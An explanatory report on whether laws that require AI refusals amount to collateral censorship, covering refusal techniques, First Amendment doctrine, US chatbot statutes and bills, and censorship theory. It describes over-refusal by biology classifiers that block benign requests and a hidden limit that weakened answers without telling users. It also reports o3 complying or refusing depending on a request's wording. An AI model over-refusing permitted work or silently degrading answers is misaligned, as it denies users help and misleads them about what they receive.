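# Do Legally Mandated AI Refusals Amount to Collateral Censorship of Users?

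## What is a mandated refusal, and when does free speech law apply to it?

A refusal occurs when an AI model declines to produce something a user has asked for. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic build refusals into their models, often on their own initiative, to keep people from using them for weapons, cyberattacks and other harms. A refusal is mandated when a developer builds it in because a law requires it or penalises its absence. Critics of such laws call the result collateral censorship, meaning that the state presses a private company to act and the company suppresses other people's speech, including lawful speech. Defenders answer that the laws restrict a product, or output that nobody has a right to, and that some harms are grave enough to justify the restriction. Most of the argument has taken place in the United States, where it centres on the First Amendment, which forbids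 government to abridge "the freedom of speech".

### Where a request can stop

Suppose a biology student asks a chatbot how a flu virus spreads from one host to another. Any textbook on infectious disease covers the subject, but the same facts are closely related to a more dangerous question, how to make a virus spread better. Developers have several ways to keep a model from answering that question, and each can also block the student's.

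Some developers remove documents from a model's training text before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for "dual-use" biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. They searched every training document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them, about 92 per cent of the main collection. In the strictest version they removed all the rest. In a milder one, a small classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) rechecked the flagged documents in the last phase of training, and the researchers put the harmless ones back. The resulting models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests and resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining aimed at restoring the missing knowledge, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Developers of biological models,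 which learn from genetic or protein sequences, have favoured this safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

A student who asked a filtered chatbot the question would probably get an incomplete or wrong answer. This is not strictly a refusal, because the chatbot does answer. But a law could require filtering as easily as refusal, and the student would lose the same information either way.

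More often the developer trains the model to decline. OpenAI used to train its models to either comply or refuse, depending on the intent a prompt suggested. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) concede in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this approach was brittle. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused to give them when the wording sounded more sinister.

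For GPT-5 the company changed the method. Trainers first give the model worked examples, which follow a written safety policy, of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and a reward steers it towards the better ones. Each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward *r* is their product:

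r = h × s

A weapon recipe with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0 earns nothing, while a careful general answer with scores of 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6. Under this scheme, the student probably gets the textbook account of transmission, but may get only generalities when asking which mutations help a virus travel through the air. OpenAI's policy draws the line at answers that would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", a standard that leaves much to judgement.

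Developers also run classifiers on the conversation itself. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it set the biology classifier to catch almost every biology question and pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that harmful and beneficial requests in biology look alike (making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against), that misuse could be catastrophic, and that the company preferred to frustrate legitimate users for a while rather than hold the model back. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and cut the blocks by about 85 per cent. The student's question should now usually go through, unless it strays into professional virology. Even the new version deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely benign, as a safety margin. This is over-refusal, meaning the refusal of lawful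 requests that fall outside the rule's purpose. The classifiers check everything the model reads, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, so a paper that the student uploads could also trigger the block.

The answer can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms on which vetted organisations may use its models for biological work. They include a verifiable identity, a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and OpenAI's right to end access "in its sole discretion". Supervised scientific education is an approved use, so the student might get access through a university but would be unlikely to get it alone. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page on a similar scheme, acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create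 "high friction" for some researchers.

### The developer's choice, a statute, or fear of a lawsuit

The student usually cannot tell why the developer set up the refusal. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise published reports on the use of AI in the Gaza war. Copilot cited "blocked content" without identifying who had blocked it or why. Sometimes users cannot see that a restriction exists. Fortune (2026) reported that a limit on Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models weakened its answers without notifying the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reported that Anthropic agreed to make the limit visible after an outcry.

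But whether the First Amendment applies depends on why the developer blocked the student's question. If the developer did so purely by its own choice, as Anthropic did with biology at the launch of Fable 5, the student has no First Amendment claim, however unreasonable the block. *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, explains that the Free Speech Clause generally constrains only government action, and that private companies may restrict speech as they like. The developer may even have a right to refuse. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that shaping a model's guardrails is an editorial choice like those the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media platforms select and arrange posts. On that view, a law *against* refusals would also raise a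 First Amendment problem.

Now suppose a state passes a law that fines any developer whose model explains how to make pathogens more transmissible. The developer adds a classifier that blocks more than the law requires, and the student gets the same notice as before. This time the government has told a company what its product may not express, and someone can challenge that in court.

Fear of a lawsuit is the less obvious case. No statute mentions pathogens, but the developer blocks virology because it worries that the victims of an attack might sue it for negligence. El Touny calls this kind of caution "strategic refusal". Although the suit would be between private parties, a court would decide it under the state's legal rules, and the state would enforce the judgment. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel suit by a city commissioner in Alabama, the Supreme Court held that such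 a judgment is an exercise of state power and must respect the First Amendment. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) applies the same reasoning to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which has since settled, a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide and framed the claim as one about faulty design. Lyons argues that the alleged harm came entirely from the chatbot's words, so a court should treat the claim as a restriction on speech, whatever its label, though this reading is contested.

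Informal government pressure can also amount to a mandate. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing another party's speech. If a developer refuses only because it fears bad publicity, the refusal is its own choice.

Real developers have mixed motives, which makes it harder to separate mandated refusals from voluntary ones. If a company would have blocked virology questions anyway, a statute requiring the block doesn't change what the student can access at first, but it does take away the company's freedom to change its policy later. Anthropic loosened its biology classifier within about two months of launch. Under a statute with heavy fines, doing so would have carried a legal risk.

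### The tests that courts apply

Once a challenger shows that the government has acted, the constitutional analysis depends mostly on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on explaining how pathogens spread is content-based. Such a law usually faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Courts have accepted both national security and the protection of children as compelling interests, so the dispute is usually over the means. A court might ask whether a rule confined to laboratory protocols would protect the public as well as a rule that also stops the student from learning how pathogens spread.

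A content-neutral law serves a purpose unrelated to the message, and courts usually apply the milder test of intermediate scrutiny to it. The law must serve an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Lyons expects privacy and disclosure rules for chatbots to count as content-neutral and have a fair chance of being upheld, but expects most laws on what chatbots may express to face strict scrutiny and fail.

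Legislators therefore have an incentive to describe a speech law as something else. Colorado banned licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy on minors and argued that the ban regulated treatment. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed, holding that the law regulated speech as applied to a counsellor who only talked to her clients. Anyone who defends a mandated refusal as mere product regulation will have to deal with this decision. The comparison is imperfect, because the case involved a human speaker and a law that favoured one viewpoint over another, which courts treat as worse than a restriction on a whole subject.

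Some speech gets little or no protection. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024) describes a few categories that government has more leeway to regulate, including fraud, defamation, incitement, true threats, obscenity and speech integral to a crime. Neither the student's question nor an ordinary answer to it falls into any of these categories.

A law aimed at unprotected speech or at conduct can still be unconstitutionally overbroad if it also forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate applications. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty because it could also cover hunting videos. Overbreadth doctrine is unusual in letting a challenger rely on harm to people who are not in court, so a developer could point to the student's lost answer. But the Court has made such challenges hard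 to win. Since *Moody*, judges must consider the full range of a law's applications and weigh the unconstitutional ones against the rest.

Vagueness is a separate defect. A law is too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Judges worry especially about vague speech laws because people who are unsure what is illegal also avoid lawful speech, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A developer does much the same thing when it builds a safety margin into its software's refusals. If a statute banned "dangerous biological information" without defining the phrase, a cautious company would widen that margin and refuse more lawful requests. Courts tolerate more imprecision when the penalties are civil rather than criminal.

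A prior restraint stops speech before it occurs, typically through a court order or a licensing rule, and courts are especially hostile to it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that requiring government approval before a model's release would be an administrative prior restraint, and that courts would probably allow it. It is less clear whether a mandated refusal is a prior restraint. It stops an answer before anyone has found the answer unlawful. But if the statute only imposes a fine after the output, the company is the one blocking the answer, and the state can argue that it merely punishes violations.

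### Four questions

The dispute over mandated refusals divides into four questions, one of which is whether a model's output is speech. Barthold says it is, largely because Americans have a right to receive information from any source. In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, Thayer (2026) thinks chatbots work more like interactive services and deserve far weaker protection. If the output is not speech and nobody's right to receive it is at stake, a legislature needs little more than a rational basis for its law.

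If a model's output is speech, whether "collateral" is the right word depends on whose speech it is. Mark and Scher doubt that a model can be a speaker in its own right, and treat its text as an amplified form of the user's speech. If the developer is the only speaker, the law censors it directly and there is no third party to silence.

Whether the law causes lawful speech to disappear is a factual question. Answering it requires comparing the developer's refusals under the law with those it would have made without it, not just counting refusals. Anthropic's conduct in June 2026 suggests that a developer can refuse a great deal without a legal requirement.

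The remaining question is whether the state can justify the loss. By Anthropic's own assessment, Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning an ability to do harm beyond what other sources provide. If so, the state's interest is about as strong as such interests get. Under strict scrutiny, the state would still have to prove that no narrower rule, one that allowed the student's question, would protect that interest.

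## Which laws require AI models to refuse?

The American laws that come closest to requiring a refusal concern suicide and sex, and most of them aim to protect children. California, New York and Illinois have passed looser laws on weapons and other catastrophes. These require a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it, so one company could answer the biology student's question about flu and another could refuse, and both could be obeying the law.

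A single verb in a law can also change what a chatbot must refuse. Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks for help with an essay on why Romeo and Juliet kill themselves. A law against "suicide content" seems to cover the answer. A law against encouraging suicide probably doesn't, though a company might still have its chatbot refuse to avoid the risk of a lawsuit.

### Suicide and sexual content

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, regulates "companion chatbots". The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines these as systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a general assistant such as ChatGPT may well qualify, as well as apps that sell virtual friends. The law exempts bots that businesses use only for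 customer service or technical help.

The operator can't let people use the chatbot without a protocol to stop it from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. This duty covers adults as well as children, and it isn't limited to content that encourages suicide. The legislature didn't define "suicide content", so on a literal reading it includes the *Romeo and Juliet* essay and a nurse's question about warning signs.

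An operator could reply that the law requires only a protocol, and that a sensible protocol would allow the essay. That is probably the better reading, since the literal one would stop a chatbot from discussing suicide prevention. But relying on it is risky because of another clause. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and describe their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions", wording that literally includes helpful responses. Operators must also report how many crisis referrals they issued, but not how many harmless answers they blocked, so the state can't use the reports to measure over-refusal.

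The rule on sexual content is narrower. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The rule doesn't cover written sex education. It is less clear when an operator "knows" a user's age. That may depend on what information the company collects and on a separate California law about age checks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, has since proposed a bill that would replace "reasonable measures" with a plain duty to prevent the output, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 300*.

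Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by message, conversation or user. If a faulty protocol injured 10,000 people and each person counted as one violation, the minimum damages would be $10 million. The law has no safe harbour, and complying with it does not excuse a company from its duties under other laws.

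In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which amends the section of California's SB 243 containing the duties on suicide and sexual content and adds a new chapter on children's safety (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2026). It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law limits minors' time with chatbots, requires safety plans, and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. Public prosecutors can enforce the law, and children and parents can sue for harm (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

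Adam's Law may also affect adults. It requires an operator either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). A company that would rather not check ages may therefore give adults the children's version, including any refusals built into it. The parental alerts could also make teenagers more careful about what they ask. The sixteen-year-old with the essay, for example, might worry that an inaccurate detector will alert a parent.

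In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a harsher bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, on the same day that he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence or of sexually explicit interactions. Developers can make such output rare, but they can hardly show that a model is incapable of it. Newsom warned that the bill could amount to a total ban on companion chatbots for minors.

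Other states have mostly chosen rules that resemble SB 243. Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), a law firm's midyear review, lists companion chatbot laws in New York, Washington, Oregon, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa and Idaho. New York's is in force and the others take effect during 2027. Operators must typically take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content, or content that *promotes* self-harm, when they know that the user is under 18. Iowa's and Idaho's laws cover any public chatbot whose main purpose is to simulate human conversation. Minnesota's HF 1606 instead addresses fake nude images of real people.

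By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that many of the bills copy content restrictions that had already failed on social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms.

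### The GUARD Act's verbs

The most direct proposal in Congress is the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), or GUARD Act, which would impose criminal fines on companies for offering chatbots that do certain things to minors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in October 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and others. The Judiciary Committee then rewrote the bill, and a few of the wording changes substantially altered its effect.

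The original bill covered any chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces suicide", self-injury or imminent violence, whatever the user's age. A chatbot that explained the case for assisted dying to an adult could arguably have been promoting suicide. The committee's version covers a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to kill or injure themselves, or to commit homicide or other imminent violence. Helping with a Shakespeare essay probably would not fall under that wording.

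The new verbs also bring what the bill covers closer to speech that the law already punishes. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, points out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

The committee made a similar change to the rule on sexual content. The original would have covered a chatbot that "poses a risk" of soliciting minors to engage in or describe sexually explicit conduct, and almost any capable model poses some risk. The revised rule covers a chatbot that "erotically describes" such conduct to minors or gives them erotic material. This allows sex education, although the company still has to train its chatbot to distinguish that from erotic content.

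For both offences, prosecutors would have to show that the company knew what its chatbot was doing or recklessly disregarded it. This requirement may protect a careful developer, but a company with millions of users knows that its filters will sometimes fail. If a filter fails once in every 100,000 conversations with minors, and there are 10 million such conversations a year, the company can expect about 100 failures. The committee raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence, so if courts treated this statistical knowledge as enough and each failure as an offence, the company could face up to $25 million in fines. A court might well reject that reading, but a company worried about the risk will make its chatbot refuse more often.

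The GUARD Act would also bar companies from letting minors use an "AI companion", which the bill defines as a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship by showing attachment, drawing out emotional disclosures, or keeping up a persona as a character or sentient being. Adults would have to prove their age to use one. Every chatbot, companion or not, would have to tell users regularly that it "does not provide medical, legal, financial, or psychological services". A company might worry that answering a detailed medical question would contradict this notice, and the simplest way to avoid that is to have the chatbot refuse.

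Civil liberties groups told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the bill's broad language could keep children from using chatbots for homework, and that steep fines would push companies to restrict even basic tools. The age checks support this complaint less now that the committee has limited them to AI companions. But the criminal offences still apply to general-purpose chatbots, and a company could avoid much of the risk of prosecution by excluding minors.

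The committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on April 30, 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), and sent its text to the full Senate in May. Representative Foushee's office (2026) announced a House version on the day of the committee vote. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

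It also has competitors, including a bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted that would forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or engage in romantic interactions with children (News 12 Westchester, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). The broader verb "encourage" is therefore still under consideration. In August another Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some of them on chatbots. Law360 expected these to conflict with a package that the House had already passed (*Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). By November, supporters of online safety laws had turned to the annual defence bill. The Senate's draft included wider rights to sue online platforms over child sexual abuse, according to Mollenkamp (*Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

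### Liability for harm

A legislature can also make developers liable for the harm that results from a model's output, instead of regulating the output itself. California came close to doing this for catastrophic harm with SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep them from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

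SB 1047 did not list any requests that a model had to refuse, but a developer whose model readily explained how to make a weapon would have struggled to show reasonable care. But the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and this exclusion would have covered the biology student's textbook question. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models and paid too little attention to how people used them.

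The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Hawley introduced in 2025 with Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would apply product liability law to AI systems of every size. According to its findings, it would do so "without implicating expressive speech". A developer could be liable on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The last ground is strict liability, which applies even if the developer took every possible care.

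The assertion about speech is hard to reconcile with how a claim over a chatbot's answer would work. Someone who alleges careless design normally has to prove that the developer could have reduced the risk with a "reasonable alternative design". If the harm came from something a chatbot told a user, the alternative is a chatbot that would have told the user something else, or nothing. The bill defines design to include the choice of training data and fine-tuning, both of which developers use to build in refusals. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the model should have refused, even if the bill doesn't mention refusal.

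Besides injury and death, the bill counts financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and a "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person" as harm. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could sue. A court would have to treat a product that broke an applicable safety law as defective, and could still find a product defective if it complied. A developer could therefore follow every rule about refusals and still lose a lawsuit for not refusing enough. Users who get no answer will rarely have an injury worth suing over, so almost all of the financial risk comes from answering.

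In the Bloomberg Government article, Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, notes that *Romeo and Juliet* romanticizes teenage suicide, and he doesn't think a jury should decide whether that was unreasonable. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Matthew Bergman, answers that a chatbot's output is statistical correlation and isn't meant to communicate anyone's thoughts. Even if Bergman is right, a developer who fears a jury's verdict has the same reason to block the essay.

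PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill as only introduced in late August 2026. Durbin retires in January, so reviving it in the next Congress would require a new lead sponsor. Families already sue chatbot companies under state tort law, including over a mass shooting. Alston & Bird note that a California law, AB 316, has since January 2026 stopped defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own.

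### Safety plans

After the SB 1047 veto, California passed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These risks include a model giving expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. As in SB 1047, providing information that is already public in much the same form doesn't count as a catastrophic risk.

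The developer chooses which safeguards to use, from filtering training data to vetting users. SB 53 does not list forbidden answers on biology, chemistry or hacking, and the output requirements in SB 243 and the GUARD Act do not mention those subjects.

SB 53 can still make a refusal legally enforceable. If a company's framework commits it to blocking questions about making pathogens more transmissible, and the company quietly drops the block, the state can seek a fine for breaking the framework. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic loosened its biology classifier seven months after SB 53 took effect. A company can also weaken its framework when a competitor does, which worries defenders of stricter laws.

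New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) lists the law's main duties as publishing a safety framework and reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Audits of whether companies kept their promises may make them more careful about what they promise or how well they keep to it.

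The table sets out the main statutes and bills, from direct duties about output to duties to have a plan.

| Law or bill | Duty | Enforcer and penalty | State of mind | Safe harbour | Is refusal the only practical way to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California. In force; amended September 2026 (2025 terms shown) | Keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content; take reasonable measures on sexual content for minors | Injured people: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | None for the suicide protocol; knowledge that the user is a minor for sexual content | None | For suicide content, largely |
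| GUARD Act, federal. Senate committee approved it in April 2026 | Offer no chatbot that induces minors to harm themselves or others or gives them erotic material; keep minors off AI companions | Justice Department: up to $250,000 per offence or violation. States can seek injunctions on the companion rules | Knowledge or recklessness for the criminal offences | None | For erotic material, yes, unless the company excludes minors. For self-harm, no: a supportive answer complies |
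| AI LEAD Act, federal. Introduced in 2025 | Pay for harm from careless design, poor warnings, broken warranties or dangerous defects | Victims, states and the U.S. Attorney General: damages, plus civil penalties in federal suits | Carelessness for design and warnings; none for dangerous defects | None, though courts may consider compliance with safety rules | Often, when the harm comes from an answer. Warnings may sometimes be enough |
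| SB 1047, California. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | State attorney general: for a first violation, up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | Carelessness | None, but harm from publicly available information did not count | For direct help with weapons, probably |
| SB 53, California. In force. The RAISE Act and SB 315 are similar | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | State attorney general: up to $1 million per violation | None for breaking the framework | None for breaking the framework | No. The developer chooses the means |

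### Pressure without a statute

Officials can also pressure a company without citing any rule about output. In the summer of 2025, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to major technology companies, promising to hold them accountable if they knowingly harmed minors. That September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into how chatbot makers reduce harm to children. Bloomberg Government reported both actions. A company that receives such a letter has to guess what would satisfy the sender, and having its models refuse more requests is an obvious option.

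*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the FTC was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic had warned the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models. If those changes included new refusals, users would have trouble challenging them because a subpoena is an ordinary investigative tool. Under the Supreme Court's *Vullo* decision, a challenger would have to show that officials had used the subpoena to coerce the company into suppressing speech.

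The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Neither step requires a model to refuse anything. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027 and could be more specific.

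In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers onerous. But Alston & Bird note that the order makes an exception for laws on children's safety. A state is therefore less likely to face a federal challenge if it requires AI models to refuse requests in order to protect children than if it does so to prevent a biological attack.

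## What is collateral censorship?

All of these laws put pressure on the developer, but the user goes without an answer. Legal scholars described similar arrangements long before chatbots existed. Meyerson (1995), in *Authors, Editors, and Uncommon Carriers*, coined the term "collateral censorship" and defined it as "the silencing by a private party of the communication of others". Meyerson thought cable systems and other new carriers would give in easily to legal pressure. A distributor usually has no political conviction or pride of authorship at stake, so a small legal risk may be enough to make it drop someone else's speech.

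Taken literally, the definition also covers a newspaper editor who throws away a dull letter. Balkin, a professor of constitutional law at Yale who has written about collateral censorship since 1999, adds the state to the definition in *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018). He describes collateral censorship as the state targeting one party, A, to control the speech of another, B. The state tells A to find and block what B says, or face punishment.

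Balkin's "Free Speech Is a Triangle" describes speech regulation as a triangle of governments, speakers and the private companies that run the internet's infrastructure. Under what Balkin calls "old-school" regulation, a government punishes the speaker directly. Under "new-school" regulation, it threatens or recruits the company, which then controls the speaker. The company tends to block too much because losing a few users hardly affects its business, while repeated liability for strangers' speech could seriously damage it.

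Balkin makes an exception where A and B belong to the same firm or have an editorial relationship. A newspaper can be liable for what its reporters write and even for its advertisements, because courts assume that it has an interest in defending what it prints. That assumption doesn't always hold. *New York Times v. Sullivan* was about an advertisement that criticized police treatment of civil rights demonstrators, and Balkin sees the case as a kind of collateral censorship. The Supreme Court protected the newspaper by making it harder for public officials to win libel suits, but left publishers responsible for their advertisers. The exception may also cover an AI developer if it is more like a newspaper than a web host, which depends on whose speech the output is.

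### The weakest link

In *Censorship by Proxy*, Kreimer (2006) explains why a government might target intermediaries, the parties that carry or enable other people's speech, such as web hosts and internet providers. Online speakers may be anonymous, abroad or too numerous to prosecute. But their words pass through a chain of intermediaries, and an official who wants to stop a message needs only one of them to comply.

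Kreimer's "proxy censorship" includes the effects of informal pressure as well as legal liability. The main precedent is the McCarthy era, when the First Amendment made it hard to prosecute people for their political beliefs, so congressional committees published the names of supposed communist sympathisers and expected private employers to punish them. On this view, a warning letter from state attorneys general to a chatbot company could lead to proxy censorship just as a statute could.

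Kreimer cites a case from Pennsylvania, where state officials demanded that internet providers block about 400 web addresses that allegedly held child pornography. A federal court found that the providers had also cut off around 1.2 million innocent websites. In all but one instance, the providers complied without waiting for a court to rule. When one provider insisted on a court order, the state's attorney general issued a press release that in effect accused it of helping paedophiles.

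Much of that damage occurred because the providers found it easier to block whole groups of sites than single pages. A chatbot can be more selective. For example, GPT-5's training rewards a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details. But being more selective doesn't give a company more reason to resist demands to censor. When the voting-machine maker Diebold used bad copyright claims to suppress leaked documents about flaws in its machines, only one of the dozens of internet providers it contacted refused to comply.

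### Suppression beyond what the speaker would choose

Any law that penalises speech makes some people keep quiet. If a libel law frightens a blogger into deleting a true story, the obvious remedy is to change the libel law for everyone. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, therefore argues that the distinct harm of collateral censorship is only the *extra* speech that disappears because an intermediary is more cautious than the original speaker, whose own message is at stake, would be under the same law.

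Wu gives two reasons for the extra caution. The first is that the intermediary gains less from the speech than the speaker does. People write reviews and blog posts to build a reputation, take revenge on a bad seller, help a community or express themselves, and a website gets none of these benefits. It may earn advertising revenue, but removing one post hardly changes the total.

The intermediary also faces more risk than the author. An employee who accuses a company of fraud may have seen the evidence, but the website has to judge the accusation quickly, along with thousands of other posts. Authors also tend to be overconfident. The Supreme Court had similar worries about booksellers in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a law that punished them for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know the contents.

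Making a website liable only if it keeps a post up after a complaint doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wu points out that the website may remove whatever anyone complains about, which lets a company get rid of accurate criticism by objecting to it.

### The incentive in numbers

A simple model shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that publishing something is worth *v* to a person or company, that the chance of liability is *p*, and that the penalty is *L*. Someone who cares only about the average financial result will publish if the value exceeds the expected penalty:

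v > p × L, or equivalently p < v / L

In a hypothetical case, liability for a post carries a $100,000 penalty, the post is worth $1,000 to its author, and it earns its host $1. The author would publish the post if the chance of liability were below 1 per cent, but the host would publish it only if the chance were below 0.001 per cent.

Now suppose that the post is an employee's true account of fraud, with a 0.5 per cent chance that a court will wrongly find it libellous. The expected penalty is $500, so the author would publish the post but the host would remove it. In Wu's terms, every post with a risk between 0.001 and 1 per cent is part of the collateral loss. Posts above 1 per cent disappear too, but their authors would have withheld them anyway.

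Legal fees make the host even more cautious. If 1 in 1,000 such posts led to a lawsuit that cost $20,000 to defend, the expected cost would be $20 per post, twenty times what the host earns from each one, even if it won every case.

The same calculation works for a chatbot. Suppose the answer to the biology student's question about flu is worth $20 to the student and earns the developer a margin of one cent, though real margins may be quite different. If the student had to bear the $100,000 penalty, the answer would be worth getting at any risk below 1 in 5,000. The developer, who does bear it, gains from answering only if the risk is below 1 in 10 million.

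| Who decides | Assumed value of the speech | Highest acceptable chance of a $100,000 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a post | $1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Host of the post | $1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| User asking a question | $20 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Developer answering it | $0.01 | 1 in 10 million |

If the answer has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to liability, the expected penalty is ten cents. That is far less than the $20 the student gains but ten times the developer's margin, so the developer refuses.

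The one-cent figure may be too low, though, because a refusal can also drive a customer away. Suppose each subscriber brings in $120 of profit a year, and 1 in 100 would cancel over a refusal like this one. Refusing would then cost the developer an extra $1.20 on average. The developer's limit would rise to about 1 in 83,000, so it would answer the question. Whether the model predicts over-refusal therefore depends heavily on how users react. Anthropic's decision to loosen its biology classifier suggests that user frustration can influence developers, at least when no statute requires the blocks.

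But users can react only to what they notice. Kreimer observes that an internet provider might lose many customers if it blocked all pornography, but might not if it secretly blocked a third of it. Anthropic made its hidden limit on AI research visible only after users found out about it and complained.

### Wu's two exceptions

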